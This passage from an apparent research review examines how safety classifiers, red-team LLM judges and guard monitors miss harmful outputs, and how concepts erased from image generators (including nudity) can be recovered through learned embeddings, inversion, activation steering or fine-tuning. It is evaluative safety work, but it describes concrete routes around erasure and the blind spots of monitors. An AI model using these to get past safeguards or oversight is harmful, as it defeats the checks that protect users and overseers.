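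The classifier's count of unsafe outputs fell by 92% in English and 94% in Chinese, while the human count fell by 97% in both. The classifier flagged fewer outputs than people did before the edit and more afterwards. After the edit, it missed at most three unsafe outputs per language, so there was very little hidden leakage, but three is too few to calculate a useful miss rate. The researchers chose Qwen2-7B because its text degraded least, and the classifier might do worse on models whose outputs are harder to read.

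### Toxicity without toxic words

Hidden leakage seems most likely where a text insults a group without using abusive language, for example by politely stating a stereotype. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes earlier research in which models performed poorly on such *implicit* hate speech and relied heavily on mentions of demographic groups. This reliance could cause false alarms when a harmless text mentions gay people and misses when a hateful text avoids the usual words.

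*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to write implicitly toxic replies and ran several older classifiers on them. The classifiers labelled between 58% and 97% of the replies harmless, with Perspective at the top of that range. The same classifiers did well on existing collections of implicit hate speech, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee that a classifier would recognise implicit toxicity written by a newer model. An ordinary chatbot that was not asked for such replies would produce them much less often.

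A detoxification method may have the same weakness as its detector. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, retested DExperts, a 2021 method that changes the probability of each next word $x$ according to

$$P(x)\propto P_{\text{base}}(x)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(x)}{P_{\text{anti}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $P_{\text{base}}$ comes from the original model, $P_{\text{expert}}$ from a copy trained on harmless comments and $P_{\text{anti}}$ from a copy trained on toxic ones. Both sets of comments come from Jigsaw. The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A swear word is much more likely under the toxic copy, so the fraction is small and the word becomes rare. A polite stereotype consists of ordinary words, which may be about equally likely under both copies. If so, the fraction is close to 1 and the method barely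 changes their probabilities.

If Perspective also relies on abusive words, the stereotype will get past both the intervention and the detector for the same reason. This is probably the most plausible shared blind spot in the toxicity research, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

Surana and colleagues found that none of DExperts' continuations of ordinary web prompts scored above Perspective's threshold, compared with 4.2% for the original GPT-2. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech, 1.5% of DExperts' continuations did. They treat this 1.5% as a gap in the method's robustness, but the real gap could be larger. If Perspective caught only a quarter of the toxic continuations and raised no false alarms, 6% would be toxic.

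The perfect score also depends heavily on using ordinary prompts. In Saglam and Kalogerias's test on their difficult prompts with GPT-2 Large, DExperts reduced the share of prompts with a flagged continuation only from 63.9% to 56.2%.

Some researchers also use a detector trained for implicit toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which looks for the training examples that make a model toxic, uses ToxiGen-RoBERTa because Detoxify was trained mostly on explicit examples. By ToxiGen-RoBERTa's scores, ordinary toxicity filtering reduced the probability of toxic text by 27%, from 56.3% to 41.0%, while IF-GUIDE reduced it by a factor of 2.4, or about 58%. A detector with a different training set is an improvement on a second classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels, but human labels would still be needed to show how much implicit toxicity the detector misses.

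Classifiers can also miss explicit abuse, particularly outside English. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Optimus* (2025), whose tests were not limited to implicit toxicity, found that Perspective's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, averaged only 70% across offensive and more specialised toxic text.

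### Red-team judges and human verdicts

Researchers who attack chatbots usually use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with 6,642 human labels. The team applied five attacks to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A judge called StrongREJECT scored every reply, and people labelled only replies it had flagged. They rated each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful, because the labels measured whether the model complied.

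People found 1,437 of the replies harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). The paper appears to have swapped the two percentages. Its description of the ratings supports this, since higher ratings were less common. About 78% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were therefore false alarms, though the rate would differ in a sample with another mix of attacks and models.

The team then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of them were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. When the team sent the harmful requests without disguising them, one judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

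Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On replies from Llama, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The "coin flip" in the title describes judges' accuracy on a difficult set of replies. Most attacks produce an obvious refusal, which a judge easily recognises, but StrongREJECT had already removed nearly all of those. The remaining harmless replies had each fooled at least one judge. Accuracy on all the replies would presumably be much higher. The result is still a serious problem for red-teaming, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply.

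### Attacks that use the judge's feedback

An attack can exploit a judge's errors even if nobody intends it to. *A Coin Flip for Safety* divides its five attacks by how they use a judge. Three don't use its verdicts in the search, one generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, and one uses a judge's scores to improve the prompt. (The groups may not be entirely clean, since the paper's description of one attack in the first group mentions feedback from a safety judge.)

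An attack that selects the most harmful-looking of many replies is best-of-n with the aim reversed, so it favours replies that the judge wrongly flags. In the example the researchers highlight, this attack had the highest success rate when measured by the judge and the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

The best comparison for direct feedback is between two versions of the same attack, one with a judge's feedback and one without. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's replies was 0.64 without the feedback and 0.48 with it. This suggests that feedback from a judge pushes an attack towards replies that look harmful but aren't. However, the comparison covers only one judge and one model, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

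Across the attacks that the researchers followed step by step, human ratings of harm didn't consistently rise as the search continued. The researchers think the attacks mainly stop the model from refusing and don't make its answers more harmful. Their sample may also hide some progress, because StrongREJECT had filtered out most refusals from every stage.

The correction multiplies an attack's reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. If the reported success rate is 90% and the judge's precision is 20%, the corrected rate is 18%. This can be too low when each request has several flagged replies, because only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. If 22% of flags were correct and the errors were independent, ten flagged replies would include at least one harmful one 92% of the time. Errors on the same request are probably related,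 so the real figure would be lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request for this reason.

The correction also works in only one direction. Let $F$ be the share of replies that the judge flags, $P$ its precision and $m$ its miss rate. The true share of harmful replies is

$$\frac{F\,P}{1-m}.$$

If a judge flags 30% of replies and half of those flags are correct, multiplying the flag rate by the precision $P$ gives a harmful share of 15%. If the judge also misses a fraction $m$ = 40% of harmful replies, the true share is 25%. Labels on flagged replies can give $P$ but not $m$, so the corrected rate for individual replies is too low whenever the judge misses any harmful replies.

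Agreement between judges doesn't solve the problem either, because for some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but each was right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that the other three judges had all misjudged. Their errors were clearly related, but this doesn't show whether the cause was shared ancestry or that some replies are hard for any judge.

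### Sampling the outputs that classifiers pass

Neither large study is well suited to finding hidden leakage. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes no replies that StrongREJECT passed, because the researchers reasonably wanted to avoid spending their labelling budget on refusals. But one of their attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so 100 requests could produce a million replies from each model. If StrongREJECT passed nearly all of them and 0.1% of those were harmful, it would have missed about 1,000 harmful replies per model, compared with the 1,437 that people found in the whole study.

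Welbl and colleagues included low-scoring texts and weighted the results to correct for oversampling high scores. Their average human ratings can therefore reflect toxicity that Perspective missed, but only imprecisely. They planned to take 35% of the sample, or about 105 texts per system, from texts scoring below 0.25, although nearly all outputs had low scores after filtering. Even if annotators had found nothing toxic in those 105, the true share of toxic texts in that range could still have been as high as 2.8%, which would be a lot for a model whose automatic scores are close to zero.

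To estimate the total amount of toxicity, researchers should put most of their labels where most of the outputs are. Suppose 98% of outputs have low scores and 1% of those are toxic, while 40% of the high-scoring outputs are toxic. The most precise estimate comes from dividing the labels in proportion to each group's size times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the toxic share within the group. About 91% of the labels should then go to low-scoring outputs, compared with roughly a third in Welbl's study.

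Purely random sampling of those outputs takes many labels to find a few toxic ones. If 100 of 10,000 passed outputs are toxic, 1,200 labels would find only about 12 of them. A second detector with different training data, such as one built for implicit hate speech, could help direct the search. Suppose it flags 500 of the outputs, including 60 of the toxic ones. Researchers could label a random half of those 500 and a random tenth of the other 9,500, again using 1,200 labels. They would expect to find 30 toxic outputs in the first group and four in the second. Multiplying by 2 and by 10 gives the correct total, $30\times2+4\times10=100$. As in the audit that Ameur and colleagues describe, the estimate remains unbiased even if the second detector is poor.

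Researchers would need to do this before and after the intervention to learn whether the miss rate had risen. They should include prompts that tend to produce implicit toxicity, or there may be too few cases to count. They would also need several annotators per text. Agreement between Welbl's annotators was only fair (0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the annotators found it unclear how to treat sarcasm, quotations and discriminatory political opinions.

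Labelling more low-scoring text might also be easier on the annotators. In Welbl's study, 62% of annotators said the work had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language, even though the team had limited texts scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the sample to protect them.

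## Tests that try to recover an erased concept by another route

Human labels cover only what a system produces for the prompts an evaluator chose. If an altered image generator draws no cats for those prompts, cats will seem to be gone even if the labels are perfect, although a different kind of input might bring them back. Recovery tests supply the concept through something other than ordinary text, such as part of a picture, and check whether the generator then draws it. This standard is stricter than recovering gender from a text embedding with a newly trained classifier, because the concept has to reappear in a generated picture.

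These tests can find leakage that prompts miss, because most erasure methods change how the generator responds to particular words and may leave it able to produce the same picture in other ways.

### Blocking a request or removing the knowledge

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erased concept can stop appearing. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the generator can still draw the concept, but the text no longer steers it there. In *destruction-based removal*, the generator becomes unlikely to draw the concept at all. In both cases, an ordinary prompt produces a coherent picture of something else.

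The team applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering ten objects and three painters' styles. Besides the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk, they used probes that supply different information:

- An embedding that they had adjusted until the altered generator reproduced a set of pictures of the concept.
- A picture of the concept with a blank square in the middle, which the generator had to fill in.
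- A picture that the original generator had started, running the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps before the altered one took over.
- Extra random noise at each step, which lets the generator wander towards pictures that it normally steers away from.

The conference version adds a small classifier that recognises the concept in partly denoised pictures and steers the generator towards it. The table shows how often ResNet-50 recognised the erased object. It recognised the object in 78% of the original generator's pictures.

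| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Original's first 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
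| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. RECE also looks fairly safe under UnlearnDiffAtk, but a learned embedding brings the object back more than half the time. The three methods at the bottom resist most of the probes, but after these erasures ResNet-50 recognised unerased concepts only 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four methods.

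Task Vector trains the generator to draw the concept and then shifts the weights the opposite way. It resists both learned embeddings and UnlearnDiffAtk fairly well, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the edited model filled in a recognisable version.

Recognition rates for masked pictures can overstate how well a model recovers an erased concept, because the classifier, ResNet-50, saw the whole picture and the mask hid only about a fifth of it. ResNet-50 recognised the object in 66.8% of Task Vector's completed pictures, but also in 61.7% of those from gradient ascent, which filled in little that was meaningful. Inside the mask alone, CLIP similarity to the concept was 29.5 for the original generator, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO. By this measure, Task Vector completes the concept nearly as well as UCE, the method most vulnerable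 to learned embeddings.

### Learned embeddings and inverted pictures

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested another route, *inversion*, which image-editing software often uses. Inversion runs the denoising process backwards, from a finished picture to the noise that would produce it. The generator then starts from that noise instead of random noise.

The researchers used three methods to erase ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They prepared the input sometimes with the altered generator and sometimes with the original, as an outsider without access to the altered weights would have to. They then used an object detector, GroundingDINO, to check the pictures for the erased object. It detected the object in 96.1% of the pictures that the original generator made from ordinary prompts.

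| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the altered generator | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Picture inverted on the altered generator, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Picture inverted on the original, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
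| Picture inverted on the original, prompt naming the object | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Receler is trained against adversarial prompts, and the Ring-A-Bell attack didn't raise the rate at which the erased concept reappeared. An embedding learned on the altered generator raised that rate to 56%, so resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to others.

Embeddings learned on the original generator worked less well, but using slightly noisy reference pictures raised the rates to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. Receler's rate rose only slightly, to 15.1%.

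In the last two rows, naming the object makes it less likely to appear, as avoidance predicts. UCE edits only the layers that process the text, so the edit has little effect when the prompt is empty and takes effect when the prompt contains the forbidden word.

### Directions taken from the original generator

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, act on the generator's internal activations and leave the prompt and weights alone. Their method, SAE-Audit, works as follows:

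1. They give the original generator pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same busy pavement.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features, lets them compare the original and altered generators. They select 30 features that respond to the concept in the original and whose response weakens after erasure.
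3. They add the original's average response on those features, the difference between "cat" and "dog", to the altered generator's activations at every step.
4. They test this fixed direction on new scenes, against a control that puts the same values on randomly chosen features.

The team tested each of six erasure methods on 13 concepts. They dropped 11 of the 78 combinations for having too few pictures that met their conditions, mostly because the altered generator still drew the concept from an ordinary prompt. They counted a combination as recovered if the selected direction's success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the control's and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test.

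| Kind of concept | Combinations recovered | Success with selected direction | Success with random directions | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 68% | 4% | Object classifiers |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66% | 5% | NudeNet |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 | 24% | 1% | CLIP for three of four artists |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 17% | 1% | CLIP |

The recovery counts are somewhat inflated because the team tried two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene and counted the better result for each combination. Used alone, the rules recovered 37 and 22 of the 67. The success rates come from the better rule. Shi and colleagues also reused test scenes during development and call these results exploratory.

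All five successful recoveries were of Seurat's style. The failures for Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner don't show that the generators could no longer produce those styles. When the team added the whole average difference in activations instead of 30 selected features, 9 of the 14 combinations for those painters passed a slightly looser recovery threshold. A learned embedding also restored Van Gogh's style in every test picture after erasure with ESD-x.

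### Positive verdicts and faithful pictures

A detector can register a recovery even when the picture doesn't match the prompt. When the team used the selected direction at one set of sites in the network, the detector found a bicycle in every test picture for all five erasure methods they could test on bicycles. The prompts described a person with a bicycle, but repeated bicycle frames filled the scene. A separate check found a person in only 1% of these pictures, compared with at least 99% of those from the original and altered generators.

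The Seurat result is also weaker than it looks. The CLIP detector chose among 45 labels, mostly artists' names. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", success fell from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE. On the original generator's pictures, it fell only from 88% to 75% in the ESD-x comparison and stayed at 89% in the UCE comparison. The direction evidently restored a general pointillist style more than Seurat's own.

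Human labels give a better measure of recovery for one combination, cats erased with UCE. Three raters judged 20 pictures per condition. They recognised a cat in 12 pictures with the selected direction, 2 with a random direction and 1 with no intervention. Ten of the pictures with the selected direction met every criterion, including the requested setting.

The same combination suggests that the ImageNet classifier also misses many recovered cats. It found a cat in 21 of 48 new pictures from the original generator (44%) and in 7 of 48 made with the selected direction (15%). In separate samples, people recognised cats in 90% of the original generator's pictures and 60% of those made with the selected direction. If the human rates also hold for the new pictures, the classifier missed at least 51% of the original generator's cats and at least 76% of the recovered ones.

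This fits the first part of the hypothesis, that detectors miss a larger share of what remains after an intervention. The estimate is rough because there are only 20 pictures per condition. Recovered cats may also be malformed, which would make them hard for any classifier to recognize, whatever its origins.

The result was much weaker in a trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator. After erasing English springer spaniels from it, the team found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected direction, 8 with a random direction and 6 with neither.

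### Recovery by fine-tuning

Once developers release a generator's weights, anyone can train it further. Shi and colleagues reimplemented an attack that fine-tunes the altered generator for 200 steps, using the original as a guide. After ESD-x had erased Van Gogh's style, the attack restored it in every test picture, while SAE-Audit's direction restored it in none. After either version of ESD had erased nudity, the attack restored it in 76% of pictures, while the direction restored it in 41% for one version and 8% for the other.

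Users may also undo an erasure by accident. *Erased but Recoverable* reports that erased concepts can return after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion, which people use to teach a generator a new subject or style. Some of the network's attention heads, the units that combine information from different places, change little during ordinary fine-tuning. After erased generators were trained further, the outputs of these heads were closer to those in the original generator than the outputs of other heads were. The paper therefore proposes leaving these heads unchanged during erasure, so that later training has less to reverse.

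The paper aims to make erasure survive fine-tuning on pictures unrelated to the erased concept. If the concept returned after such fine-tuning, that would be especially good evidence that it had stayed in the weights, because the new pictures couldn't have supplied it.

### Whether the probe finds the concept or supplies it

An objection to most of these tests is that a tester who gives the generator a detailed description of a church, in whatever form, may be teaching it to draw one rather than discovering that it still could.

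Tests that use inverted pictures are the most prone to false positives. Generating from an inverted picture nearly retraces the steps of the inversion, so a generator might return the picture whether or not it had ever learned what the picture shows. With an empty prompt and inversion on the altered generator, all three erasure methods scored between 93% and 95%, close to the original generator's 96% with ordinary prompts, as would be expected if the altered generators were only reproducing the pictures they were given.

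Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the inverted noise retains information about the concept, but still take the high rates as evidence that erasure only disrupts the link between text and image. Their own defence gives the objection some support. When they put fresh noise in the parts of the noisy picture associated with the object, the rates fell to 35% for ESD, 54% for UCE and 42% for Receler.

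SAE-Audit has better controls. Besides random directions, Shi and colleagues tried directions for a different concept, which succeeded 4% of the time on average. Features that still responded after the erasure also succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 22% for the selected features at the same sites. So the effect depends on the particular direction, not on general disturbance.

But a specific direction can still supply the concept. In an earlier version of the audit, the team added the cat direction while prompting an altered generator for dogs. A classifier found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 when the direction was random and 2 when none was added. Shi and colleagues therefore say that the audit measures how the generator responds to supplied information. They leave open how much knowledge remains.

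However, the direction supplies very little information. It is the same for every scene and every position in the picture, so it can't specify where a particular cat's ears should go. When the result is a whole cat in the right setting, the altered generator must have contributed most of the image. The objection is much stronger for the fragments of fur the audit sometimes produced.

Adding extra noise largely avoids the objection, because only the ordinary prompt supplies information about the concept. In Lu and colleagues' test, it raised the recognition rate for ESD-x from 3.6% to 30.7%, though a standard sampler with normal randomness already reached about 20%. However, the probe makes 24 pictures and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept. When Shi and colleagues repeated it across their own combinations, it succeeded 4% of the time with a single picture and 39% with the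 best of 24. If each picture had an independent 4% chance, at least one of 24 would succeed 62% of the time. The probe therefore finds real leakage, but it may be finding rare pictures that a larger sample of ordinary outputs would also contain.

A more decisive control would be a generator trained from scratch without the concept. If a probe produced cats as often from that generator as from one with cats erased, its success on the second would not be evidence of whether the erasure worked. None of the three studies appears to include this control. The filtered generators that Friedrich's team released are close to such a control for nudity, although the filter may have missed some nude pictures.

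If users can get the forbidden picture, the source of the information may not matter for safety. But we have to compare that result with what users could do without the erased model. Someone who can copy activations from the original generator already has that generator and can use it to make the picture.

### Which detectors confirm the recovery

Trying to recover an erased concept by another route tests only part of the shared-blind-spot hypothesis if the detector stays the same. If the attack recovers the concept but a CLIP-based detector misses it, the attack still counts as a failure. Negative results are therefore weak evidence that the concept was erased, while positive results mainly need a check for false alarms.

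In SAE-Audit, CLIP scored most of the styles and all the copyrighted concepts, which are also the groups with the least recovery. A shared blind spot could produce that pattern. But the CLIP detector for Van Gogh recognised the style in every picture when a learned embedding restored it, so it wasn't blind to the style. And the selected direction never recovered Monet under any of the six methods, although the detector there was a separate artist classifier. (That classifier recognised only 47% of the original generator's Monets.)

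Lu and colleagues scored pictures with both CLIP and ResNet-50, which allows another rough comparison. With an ordinary prompt, each score dropped from the original generator to the altered one, and the comparison is of how much of that drop was recovered when the original ran the first ten steps. For UCE, 92% of the drop in CLIP similarity was recovered, against 78% of the drop in ResNet-50's recognition rate. For STEREO, the figures were 77% and 27%. CLIP showed more recovery than ResNet-50 for six of the seven methods and about the same for gradient ascent, whereas a shared blind spot should have made CLIP show less. The comparison is inexact because CLIP similarity can rise for a partial resemblance that ResNet-50 wouldn't count, and because the CLIP averages include painters' styles.

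*M-ErasureBench* uses GroundingDINO to score all its results, so it offers no such comparison. Weng and colleagues don't say which encoders GroundingDINO uses, and they report no human check of its scores.

CLIP can also limit a test when it selects the images for the final detector. In the noise probe, ResNet-50 scored only the image that CLIP had selected from each set of 24. If one of the other 23 contained the erased object in a form that CLIP didn't recognise, ResNet-50 could not detect it. Running ResNet-50 on all 24 would show how often that happened.

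## How far model judges make the same mistakes

Adding detectors helps less the more often they make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often language models acting as judges do this, mostly on ordinary questions with known answers, though a few recent studies cover safety classifiers.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

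Kohli then calculated the correlation $\phi$ between the errors of every two judges, which is 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.391. The earlier formula for the variance of a panel's mean error converts this into a number of *effective votes*, meaning the number of unrelated judges whose mean error would vary as much as the panel's:

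$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18.$$

At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.391). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula directly gives a ratio of variances only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. That is nearly true here, because the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

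The formula also requires correlations between errors, not between scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies it to the scores of 13 judges. The average correlation between scores was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which gives 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes respectively. Scores also correlate when judges correctly recognise the same good answers, so these figures probably understate how much the judges add.

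All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, so their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks. The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulated panel whose members make the same kinds of errors independently of one another.

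| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier of two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

RewardBench had the fewest effective votes and the highest accuracy. Effective votes measure how much the extra judges add, and are a poor measure of the panel's accuracy. The best single judge also has an unfair advantage, because identifying it requires the correct answers.

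More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried estimating each judge's reliability from the votes alone, and weighting judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and independent panels. A third method, which used the error correlations, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on the hypothesis task. On the first task, no weighting could have corrected the 51 items that every judge got wrong. At least one judge was right on roughly 230 other items that the panel got wrong, but the methods rarely identified that judge.

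Some of the overlap may come from the models understanding the labels differently from people. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling something a contradiction when people didn't. If the models apply that label more broadly than people do, this resembles two developers using a different list of body parts from the annotators. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

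People seem to make less similar mistakes than model judges do, since samples of ten human labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. But Kohli scored people against their own majority, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. Of these tasks, only part of RewardBench concerns safety.

### Similar models and the judges that favour them

Kohli's panel is small, but models' errors also overlap in much larger sets. Kim and colleagues found that when two models in a set of 349 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In a separate set of 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

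Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A language model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same average for two unrelated models that are as accurate as the first two and whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.

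For example, suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Unrelated models would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}=0.52$. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is $0.24/0.48=0.5$.

Goel's team gave nine models free-text answers from 39 other models and had them judge the answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model was in fact more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

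A judge could overrate related models because they share its mistakes, even without favoring its own family. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A judge that grades this way passes a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and fails a correct answer if its own answer is wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models.

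Goel's team also found, as Kim's did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, replacing each judge on a panel with a more capable one would reduce each judge's errors, but the judges would share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

I think the trend is weaker evidence of growing blind spots than it seems. Strong models mostly fail on the hardest questions, including any whose official answer is wrong. If several strong models all gave the right answer to such a question, the analysis would count it as a shared error. A tempting wrong option would also make unrelated models look similar, because $c_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options.

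### How much the model family adds

Choosing a detector from another developer removes only the errors that come from a shared family. In Kohli's first task, the average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. There were only two same-developer pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. On RewardBench, the difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs was larger, at 0.11.

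*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) found a bigger difference at Amazon. The study used seven models, each with three prompts, to check generated labels for 12,726 product listings, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But each "family" was a single model with three prompts, so 0.53 measures how closely a model's errors match across rewordings of the same question. The correlation between models from different developers was almost two-thirds as high.

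The 21 judges had only 2.6 effective votes, yet their majority was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. This looks better for panels than Kohli's results do, but the labels favoured the panel. The team accepted the generated label without human review whenever the majority agreed with it, which happened for 89% of listings. An expert settled the other 1,416 cases and sided with the panel in 786 of them (56%).

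The team also asked two experts to check a sample of 400 accepted labels. One overturned 12 and the other overturned 5, all in cases where the judges had been divided. At those rates, the label generator and the panel's majority made the same mistake on roughly 110 to 270 listings in the full collection, so the panel missed about 11% to 22% of the generator's wrong labels. The team could not have detected these errors without the expert check.

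Model family also affects which answers a judge prefers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare answers from other models in the same families. Checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers is misleading because some families' answers are better. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had none.

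Awuni's team instead kept the answering family fixed and changed the judge, which is the same idea as the crossed comparison of detectors proposed earlier. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect, though the two annotators had agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

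Familiarity may explain much of the effect. A judge predicts text from its own family more easily, and including this predictability in the analysis reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that a judge might also favour an unrelated model with a similar writing style. The order of the answers mattered much more than family, and swapping them reversed 55% of the verdicts.

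Judges with very different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a decision model called Jev with a jury of three language models. On 83 items where Jev was confidently wrong, the jury's median verdict was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of the reference labels could be wrong instead, and people would need to recheck those items to tell.

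### Guard models that miss the same requests

Benchmarks of safety classifiers usually report each classifier's errors separately. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), for example, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. Based on these rates alone, the share of harmful items that both missed could be anywhere from 0% to 34.5%.

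Agreement rates don't measure how often model judges make the same mistakes, because two classifiers can agree when both are right or when both missed the same thing. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and 0.47 to 0.48 for the other pairs of model judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) directly measured the overlap between the safety training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and seven monitors that screen requests before the chatbot answers. A monitor adds protection only on harmful requests that the chatbot would otherwise answer.

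Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three wordings with the same aim and sent them to Gemma 4 31B. Gemma complied with 340 of the requests in the wording it answered most often. Four of the seven monitors were guard models that read only the text, and none of those four was built on Gemma. The other three read Gemma's internal activations.

| Type of monitor | Missed, all 647 requests | Missed, the 340 answered | Rise for each monitor |
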